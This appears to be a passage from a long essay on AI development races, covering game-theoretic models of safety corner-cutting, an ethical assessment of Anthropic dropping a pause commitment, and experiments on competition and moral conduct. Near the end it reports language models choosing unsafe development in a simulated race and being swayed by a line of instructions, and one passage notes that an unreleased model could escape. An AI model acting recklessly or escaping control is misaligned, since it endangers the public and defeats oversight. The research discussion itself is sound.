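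A government also has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative game, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses only one point. If holding back alone were worth −20, the state would need to be about 72 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

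Supporters of racing have a strong reply, which is that in a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race should race as well. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a good argument for seeking an agreement, but not for keeping a promise that a rival has refused to make. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, which would also require more than one of them to hold back.

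Supporters could also argue that they want only a modest lead, without assuming it would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But if the lead would be modest, falling behind would also do only modest damage, which makes it harder to claim that the country must give up its safety rules to survive.

### Who benefits from the emergency

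People who declare an emergency often gain from it. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London describes how new military technology companies present AI weapons as morally necessary to protect democracy. Many of their backers are venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail and perhaps one in ten to grow enough to cover the losses. The companies are therefore under pressure to grow quickly, and they need real wars to test and improve their products. Schwarz allows that some executives may sincerely believe a country sometimes needs weapons to avoid war, but they still have a financial incentive to present their products as necessary.

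A company's claim that there is an emergency can be true even if the company profits from it. Companies that sold air defences to Ukraine made money from the war, but Ukraine did need them. Outsiders with nothing to gain may also know too little to judge. The conflict of interest is still a reason to have somebody else decide, or at least to make the company argue from facts that others can check.

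Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, suggested which facts might matter in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991). He wanted to know when a company may do something undesirable because its competitors already do it. His five conditions are roughly these:

1. refusing would cause the company serious harm that it cannot avoid;
2. joining in would not directly do serious harm to others;
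3. joining in would not encourage others to behave badly;
4. refusing would not discourage others from the practice;
5. refusing would cause other people serious harm that the company cannot otherwise prevent.

Green is more lenient than Walzer about how grave the danger must be, since going out of business can satisfy the first condition. But his third and fourth conditions are demanding, because they require the company to imagine that its reasoning is public and that anyone in the same position may follow it. Richard De George, in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), pointed out that children try the excuse "everybody's doing it" on their parents without success. That is a fair objection to the excuse alone, but Green's conditions require much more than proof that everyone is doing it.

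The fifth condition is the easiest to abuse. Green associated it with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that if they refused to cooperate with German crimes, the Germans would take direct control and make people suffer even more. He thought the reasoning was valid but that its predictions usually proved tragically wrong. The councils were acting under a terror that no company faces. If people with so much reason to get the answer right could misjudge the consequences of refusing, a company should be very cautious about the same argument when it has a financial interest in the conclusion.

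Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment probably meets the first condition, because pausing alone for a long time could have ruined the company, though no pause was due at the time. It also meets the second, because changing a policy harms nobody directly. Releasing a dangerous model under the new policy might harm people directly, so Anthropic would have to apply the second condition again before doing so.

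The decision is hard to justify under the third condition. If every company may drop a safety promise when it becomes expensive and rivals have not made the same one, nobody has much reason to believe such promises. It is uncertain whether the decision meets the fourth condition. Karnofsky may be right that no rival would have paused because Anthropic did, but many companies had copied Anthropic's framework, so its example clearly had some influence. The fifth rests on Anthropic's forecast that the world would be less safe if the company fell behind, which it had an obvious interest in believing.

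On this evidence, Green's conditions would support Anthropic giving up only the standards it could show were impossible to meet and keeping the promise to pause for the rest. They do not justify dropping the whole commitment.

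## When competition forces safety down: the models

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it forecast that less careful companies would keep going if it paused, leaving the world less safe. That forecast depends on assumptions about how rivals react to one another in a race, which economists and philosophers have modeled mathematically. Their models can show what a company would have to believe for cutting corners to be its best move, though they cannot show that the forecast is right. Outsiders can check some of those beliefs.

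### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

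Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams have chosen safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and the cut makes a disaster more likely in those cases, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en),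 or zero if µ is at least en.

More enmity and more teams therefore raise the risk. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety gives a team less of an advantage. If µ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

The surprising result concerns information. With µ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
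|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, so the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ, the expected value of overtaking, is greater than s(1 − e), the expected value of letting the leader win. Here e is the share of the prize a team loses when its rival wins safely. The condition holds whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety down to Δ/e, which is very low when its lead is narrow.

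There are exceptions. If µ and enmity are both low, the race is safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

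The teams in this model choose their safety level once, so they can never use what they learn to reassure or punish each other. The model therefore doesn't show that companies should keep their progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### Enmity in a two-firm race

A smaller example shows how enmity decides which game two firms are in. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from none of the papers. Each firm either takes care or cuts corners. If both do the same, each wins half the time, while a firm that cuts alone wins 80 per cent of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 2 per cent of the time and a corner-cutting winner 10 per cent. The values are those of Armstrong and colleagues: 1 for winning, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for disaster. A firm can then expect:

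- if both are careful, 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98 × (1 − e) = 0.98 − 0.49e;
- if it alone cuts, 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.98 × (1 − e) = 0.916 − 0.196e;
- if only its rival cuts, 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.90 × (1 − e) = 0.916 − 0.72e;
- if both cut, 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 × (1 − e) = 0.90 − 0.45e.

Cutting safety first is worthwhile if 0.916 − 0.196e is more than 0.98 − 0.49e. This simplifies to 0.294e > 0.064, so e must exceed about 0.22. Matching a rival that has already cut safety is worthwhile if 0.90 − 0.45e is more than 0.916 − 0.72e. This simplifies to 0.27e > 0.016, so e only has to exceed about 0.06.

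Below 0.06, a firm does best to stay careful even if its rival doesn't. Between 0.06 and 0.22, the firms are in an assurance game, and above 0.22 they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Matching a rival that has cut corners can be a firm's best move by a tiny margin and still do real harm. At an enmity of 0.1, the firm gets 0.855 by matching and 0.844 by staying careful. Matching gains it about a hundredth of the value of winning and raises everyone's chance of disaster from 8.4 to 10 per cent.

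The thresholds also depend on the inputs. If a firm that cuts corners alone wins only 60 per cent of the time, it doesn't benefit from cutting first until enmity reaches 0.49. If cutting corners carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster and the other numbers stay as they were, the threshold is 0.76. So whether competition leaves a company no choice depends a good deal on how much speed the company would gain by dropping the safeguard and how dangerous that would be.

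The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because the quantity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a firm values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −9. Armstrong and colleagues set disaster at 0 and winning at 1. On that scale losing is worth 0.9, so the firm's enmity is only 0.1. A firm that believes AI could kill everyone should therefore have low enmity, even if it badly wants to win.

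Such a company might still race if it distrusts its rivals' competence. Suppose each firm in the example believes that its own careful AI would cause a disaster 2 per cent of the time but its rival's would do so 20 per cent of the time. Each firm is then better off cutting safety first once enmity passes about 0.04. This belief is close to the one behind Anthropic's argument for staying in the race.

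### When disaster is worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues apply a similar model to two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, the model has two cut-off points. Both states race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both pause if it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too. On the scale used above, the cut-off points correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10.

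When one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake. The leader's restraint is then stable, but the other state does not copy it. This suggests that a government should worry most about a rival that is desperate to catch up.

The model somewhat favours pausing because it defines a "pause" as a slower, perfectly safe programme that can still win the race. Few people would call that a moratorium. The 15 per cent figure is the researchers' own reading of expert surveys, and two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, readers who prefer other inputs can use them in the formulas.

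*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be. Each would suffer the same disaster whoever deployed first, so the loss cancels out when a player compares its options. The loss does not cancel in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the careful state may win, and if it does, there is no disaster. The two models therefore differ on whether one party's caution can reduce the total danger, which is also the subject of the first premise of Anthropic's argument.

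### Two firms and a moving threshold

Real companies watch each other and adjust as they go. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. Development is safe while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

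Fudenberg and Koh compare firms that always go at full speed with firms that follow a strategy they call pacing. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it does. If they are a little above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on, because the wait would be long and their existing capabilities would stay dangerous throughout. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when, if ever, to wait for it.

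Which behaviour can last depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 4 per cent a month and its rival's progress lowers them by 3 per cent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. These numbers are again invented, but the cut-offs follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas:

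- Below a risk of 0.5 per cent a month, which is half of 4 − 3, the firms race.
- Between 0.5 and 2 per cent a month, racing and pacing are both stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above 2 per cent a month, which is half of 4, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. A firm with a small lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

The middle range is an assurance game. In the low range, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, so they have nothing to agree on and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. They race because a disaster costs them only their own profits, while the public bears the other losses. Better communication between the firms would not change this, but a law or a liability rule might.

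In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the result is permanent safety. If the rival never slows down, the firm loses about 1.5 per cent of the total value it would have had from racing, and that small loss is enough to make it race.

Two firms can keep each other slow if each paces for as long as the other does and races for ever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the danger is low enough that each firm would carry out this threat to race, the firms can pace permanently exactly when each does at least as well from pacing as from racing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher and firms are more patient. The result supports commitments to restraint that are conditional on rivals' restraint.

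### What rivals can see

The threat works only if the rival discovers the breach. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them, which lets a firm that breaks the agreement build up a lead before its rival notices. In the invented example above, money loses 2 per cent of its value each month and the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a month. Pacing then survives a detection delay of up to about 24 months. If the monthly risk is 0.6 per cent, the limit is about four and a half months. Pacing can survive any delay if the risk is above 2 per cent, and it fails even with a very short delay if the risk is below 0.5 per cent.

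They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company, could shorten the delay. The evaluators would have to tell rivals or the public what they found, not just the company's board. The calculation also assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. But an unreleased model can speed up a company's research, and it can escape or be stolen.

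*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, deals with trust. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again. The paper opens with a question put to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, in January 2026. He was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

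If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, roughly when the next step would raise profits by a smaller percentage than it would raise the chance of disaster. If they find out slowly enough, both may carry on until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects the other of being a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither firm would gain by changing its own choice alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or continue until disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

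More transparency does not always help here either. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before stopping too. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can therefore undo an agreement, although much faster news would restore it. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learned about each other's strength and could not respond. Learning that a rival has stopped is much more useful, since a firm can then stop too.

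### Dividing up the pressure

Competition is only one reason to hurry. A company may also be impatient for revenue or ignore the danger to others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. In Gan's model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They race during a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier.

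Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. Under a common rule that slowed all three labs equally, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which just compensates them for waiting to be paid. A racing lab wants a reduction of about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as much. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25 points for impatience, as before;
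- 0.50 points because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds;
- 7.5 points for the contest, since a month's delay hands an advantage to rivals.

The effect on speed and risk is very large:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
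| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research continues even when its share of computing power is only 0.06 per cent. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 that share is larger than a lab's entire stock at the start.

Removing the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. That share depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its research adds, the risk drops from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because each motive strengthens the other: a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to the prize. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per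 cent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

In this model, if one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve. Anthropic's argument assumed that a careful company's pause would make the others more dangerous, but in Gan's model it slows them down. Gan's labs are all equally careful, though, so a pause cannot pass influence to a reckless one. Rivals slow down after a small act of restraint if the prize is large compared with what they would keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between the two.

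The size of the contest's effect comes mostly from the model's set-up, as Gan acknowledges. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the contest's strength to produce that share. Impatience and the ignored danger explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the contest had to account for the rest. The 75 per cent risk is a judgement rather than a measurement, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

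When the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the ignored danger are enough to push labs past the 50 per cent share, even without rivalry. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though these were not specifically about a race at full speed. So someone who thinks the danger is modest has less reason to blame competition for the speed, at least in this model.

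### The White House Accord in the model

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each lab could still choose its research share and would gain as much from speed as before, so the race would stay at 18 months.

The audits could still make AI safer if they led companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the labs speed up in response to the extra safety. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs' extra speed would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

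The model does not show that the accord would produce a fall of 21 points, though that would be a considerable achievement for a voluntary agreement. Gan chose the 25 per cent share to see what would follow, and the accord does not require that increase. The finding that the accord would not slow the race is also close to an assumption, because the labs in Gan's model set their speed once and cannot react to an auditor's reports.

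Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests one way audits could affect speed. If auditors told every signatory how advanced the others' unreleased models were, a company that broke an agreement on speed would have less time to build a lead. The accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results, and it contains no agreement on speed for the auditors to check. If it had both a publication requirement and an agreement on speed, the same audits might affect speed much more than in Gan's calculation.

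### What anyone could measure

Each model treats a company or a state as a single calculating person, with no conscience and no staff who might resign. Experiments such as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which puts human players and language models into a simplified AI race, can test whether people really play this way. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms can see where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about that, so one might believe it was keeping to the agreed pace while the other saw a breach and began to race.

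Some of the models' most important inputs are almost impossible to measure. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, and surveys of experts only collect opinions about it. Enmity is a preference, and a company can easily claim to have little. A costly delay would be better evidence of low enmity, although the company might have delayed partly to please regulators or customers.

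Other inputs are ordinary business facts. Gan's contest implies that a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. Researchers could compare that with how many customers switched after past releases and how many came back once a competitor caught up. Data from past markets may be a poor guide to a takeoff, but they would be better than a number chosen to fit an assumed race. An embedded evaluator could also record how long each model existed inside a company before outsiders learned what it could do.

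The time a safeguard takes is the easiest thing to measure. In the two-firm example, the case for cutting corners weakened sharply when doing so won the race 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. A company that says competition forces it to drop a test knows how many weeks the test takes and how much computing power it uses. It could publish both figures, so anyone could judge whether the saving would plausibly decide the race.

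## What experiments show about competition and moral conduct

The race models assume that people cut corners whenever it benefits them. To find out how people behave, researchers have offered volunteers money for choices that harm someone else, and compared those who compete with those who don't. The sums are small and the volunteers are mostly students or people who signed up online, so applying the results to a company takes some care.

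### The mouse and the market

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in *Science* in which people in Bonn could either take money or save a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and looked after each one that participants saved. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

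In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life, and 46.0 per cent of them (57 of 124) took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2 per cent of the sellers (26 of 36) were willing at some point to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

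According to the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), traders can share their guilt. In a large market they can also tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will." This is close to what the older chemist told George, and to Anthropic's argument for staying in the race. But that excuse didn't apply to a pair bargaining over one mouse, because either could save the mouse by refusing to agree.

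Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) pointed out in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that the two groups in Falk and Szech's experiment also differed in how many times they chose. People who chose alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price he would take in any round. A seller who refused to trade in nine rounds and agreed in one therefore counted as willing to let the mouse die.

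They ran their own version with students in Zurich, who could share 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some students decided alone and others bargained in a market. Within each group, some had one round and others had ten. These are the shares willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
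| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a large difference, but the market made no clear difference once the number of rounds was the same. Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's worst round. Using each person's median price instead lowers the ten-round figures to about 57 per cent in both groups, still well above 41 per cent.

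About 40 per cent of the students who decided alone ten times named the same price every time, and they were no greedier than the students who decided once. Among those who changed their price, 42 per cent would take 10 francs or less even in their most generous round, and almost 90 per cent would in their least generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some felt a good choice in one round entitled them to a selfish one in another. The students also knew that only one of the ten rounds, drawn at random, would count, which may have made each choice feel less serious.

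Both experiments are weak evidence about races between rivals. The Zurich experiment had about 100 decision-makers in each group, so it could easily have missed a market effect of ten percentage points. Two people dividing 20 francs are also not rivals in the way two AI companies are, because neither can take the other's customers.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to each design an online experiment testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 of the 50 teams delivered working software. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 experiments, each of which had a group that competed and one that did not.

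The designs varied a lot. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and could lie. Everyone earned 10p for each puzzle claimed, and competitors also got 70p for claiming more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen and then divided 50p between themselves and a charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 people at the slider task won £10. In a third, experimenters gave out symbolic medals and then let people add to or reduce the money of others in their group.

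Huber and colleagues pooled all 45 experiments and found that competition made conduct slightly worse. The average effect was a Cohen's d of −0.085, meaning that conduct was 0.085 standard deviations worse with competition than without it. Researchers typically call 0.2 a small effect. If conduct follows a bell curve, a gap this size means that a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100. The plausible range for the average effect was −0.147 to −0.022.

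The results varied across designs far more than chance would explain. By a strict statistical standard, four experiments found that competition made people behave worse, one found that it made them behave better, and forty found neither. When the researchers analysed all the data in the same way, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten.

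This spread matters more than the result of any single study. If a researcher picked one of the 45 designs at random and ran it with about 400 people, the result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.477, a substantial harm, to 0.308, a clear benefit. Recruiting a million people would narrow the range only to between −0.415 and 0.246. The researcher would know very precisely what competition does in that experiment, but not what it does in general. The famous mouse experiment is also a single study, and results vary so widely between designs that it cannot prove that competition corrupts people.

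Huber and colleagues compared the 26 designs in which misconduct could help people win with the 19 in which it could not. The first group is closer to the case of a developer that skips a safety test in order to win. They found no clear difference between the groups in how competition affected moral conduct, but they had too few designs to detect a modest one. They also sorted the designs by how highly the research teams rated one another's work, and found no clear evidence that competition harmed moral conduct in the higher-rated half.

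In four of the experiments, noticeably different shares of people dropped out of the two groups, which may have skewed their results. Excluding these experiments reduces the average effect to about −0.065. All the participants were online and competed against strangers, so the average might be larger or smaller among people who know their rivals.

### Lenient garages

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This kind of leniency is illegal and exposes the public to dirtier air.

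The pattern doesn't prove that competition caused the leniency, because nobody assigned garages to crowded districts at random. But the lost customers make that explanation more convincing, because a garage whose customers can easily go elsewhere has a good reason to pass their cars. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to have this effect where firms can't compete freely on price. A garage that can't undercut its neighbour may compete by being lenient instead.

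AI companies can attract customers with lower prices instead of laxer safeguards. The comparison with garages also depends on the safeguard. A customer whose harmless questions keep setting off a model's filters may move to a laxer model, much as a driver moves to a laxer garage. Few customers would leave because a company protects its model's weights too well. The protection still costs the company money, and customers may not reward it because they can't see the difference.

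### An AI race with volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested something much closer to the race models. Online volunteers played in pairs, and 340 people completed the game. Each person played a company racing for "technological supremacy" and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid a little more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine rounds.

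Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The winner's risk was the share of rounds in which she chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of a 60 per cent race had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

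These rules imply the following average earnings, in points:

| Maximum risk | Both players always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so they have little reason to agree to be careful. At 90 per cent, two reckless players lose nearly everything, but each player is still tempted to take some risk. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win, with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

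From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent in the low-risk group and 56 per cent in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent risk than at 60, and that a separate gambling task would show who was likely to choose Unsafe, but neither prediction held. They added the low-risk group later, and its members came from a different mix of countries, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap between 64 and 56 per cent.

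They then looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. For example, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

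The size of this effect depends on the method. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, a fuller version of the same analysis gives a ratio of about 1.9. Another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be due to reckless players happening to be paired together.

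Falling behind had a less certain effect, and the results are too weak to support the claim about it in the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

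Two features of the experiment's design limit its evidence about competition and morals. Every player had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI company's shortcuts also endanger other people. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 the same two researchers and a larger team published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models played the game in place of people. They compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human players over the first five rounds:

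| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano looks almost human by this measure, but it chose its moves differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a human's next move, but it predicted very little about GPT-5.4-nano's. Most of the models also played less varied races than humans did. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns, human races fell into all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. Each model played against a copy of itself, which may have made its races more alike.

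Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This matches the payoffs in the earlier table, where two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones only at the lowest risk. The model may respond to the stakes more consistently than people do. Because its choices varied so much with the risk, its average of 33 per cent doesn't show a general preference for safety.

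The models were also very sensitive to instructions. In some races the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among humans, appetite for risk in the gambling task had almost no connection with how they played. If a company let such a model make decisions in a race, a careless line in the model's instructions could matter more than anything the company's rivals did.

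It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The study's only thorough test of this used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. The results are a poor basis for predicting what human executives would do.

### From volunteers to boards and governments

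The prize in the AI race experiment was £2, while a frontier developer may have billions of dollars at stake. Larger stakes make cheating more tempting, but they also bring scrutiny from lawyers, journalists and regulators, and a person who would keep 50p from a charity might still refuse to endanger a city. We can therefore infer little from these experiments about how large the effect is in a company.

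The effect of repetition seems more likely to carry over from the experiments to companies. A company faces the same temptation at every release, and for some commitments a single breach is enough to do the harm. If it has a 10 per cent chance of giving in each time, and the occasions are independent, its chance of giving in at least once in ten releases is about 65 per cent. The wavering students in Zurich had the same problem. This is another reason for a company to bind itself in advance.

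People's tendency to copy a rival's last move may also carry over to companies, since experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma often find similar behaviour. If it does, a company's restraint could encourage its rivals to show restraint too, although it could also let them get ahead. But players in the AI race game saw every move their rival made, whereas companies often can't see how carefully a rival tested its model and may assume the testing was poor.

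Boards and cabinets also decide as groups. Sharing a decision may let each member feel less guilty, as Falk and Szech suggested about traders, but it also gives a worried member the chance to object. None of the experiments above tested a board's decision. A study of competing teams, *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition*, does not settle how the intensity of competition affects misconduct. It cites an earlier experiment in which moderate competition produced more misconduct than weak or strong competition, so more pressure may not always make groups behave worse.

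The experimenters also assigned people to their roles at random, while companies choose their leaders and often promote those who succeed. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that human winners in the AI race had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is unsurprising in a game where Unsafe is faster. A company that promotes whoever launches first could fill its senior posts with people who cut corners, even if competition changed no one's character. A company could instead promote managers who delayed a launch for good reasons, and its promotion records would show which it has done.

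## Whether wartime exceptions stayed exceptional

Participants in the AI race experiment could lose no more than a few pounds, whereas governments at war have set rules aside when they believed their country's survival depended on it. Historians can trace what those governments did next. Four questions apply to each case: what the rule was, what emergency the government claimed, whether the claim was true at the time, and whether the practice stopped after the emergency ended.

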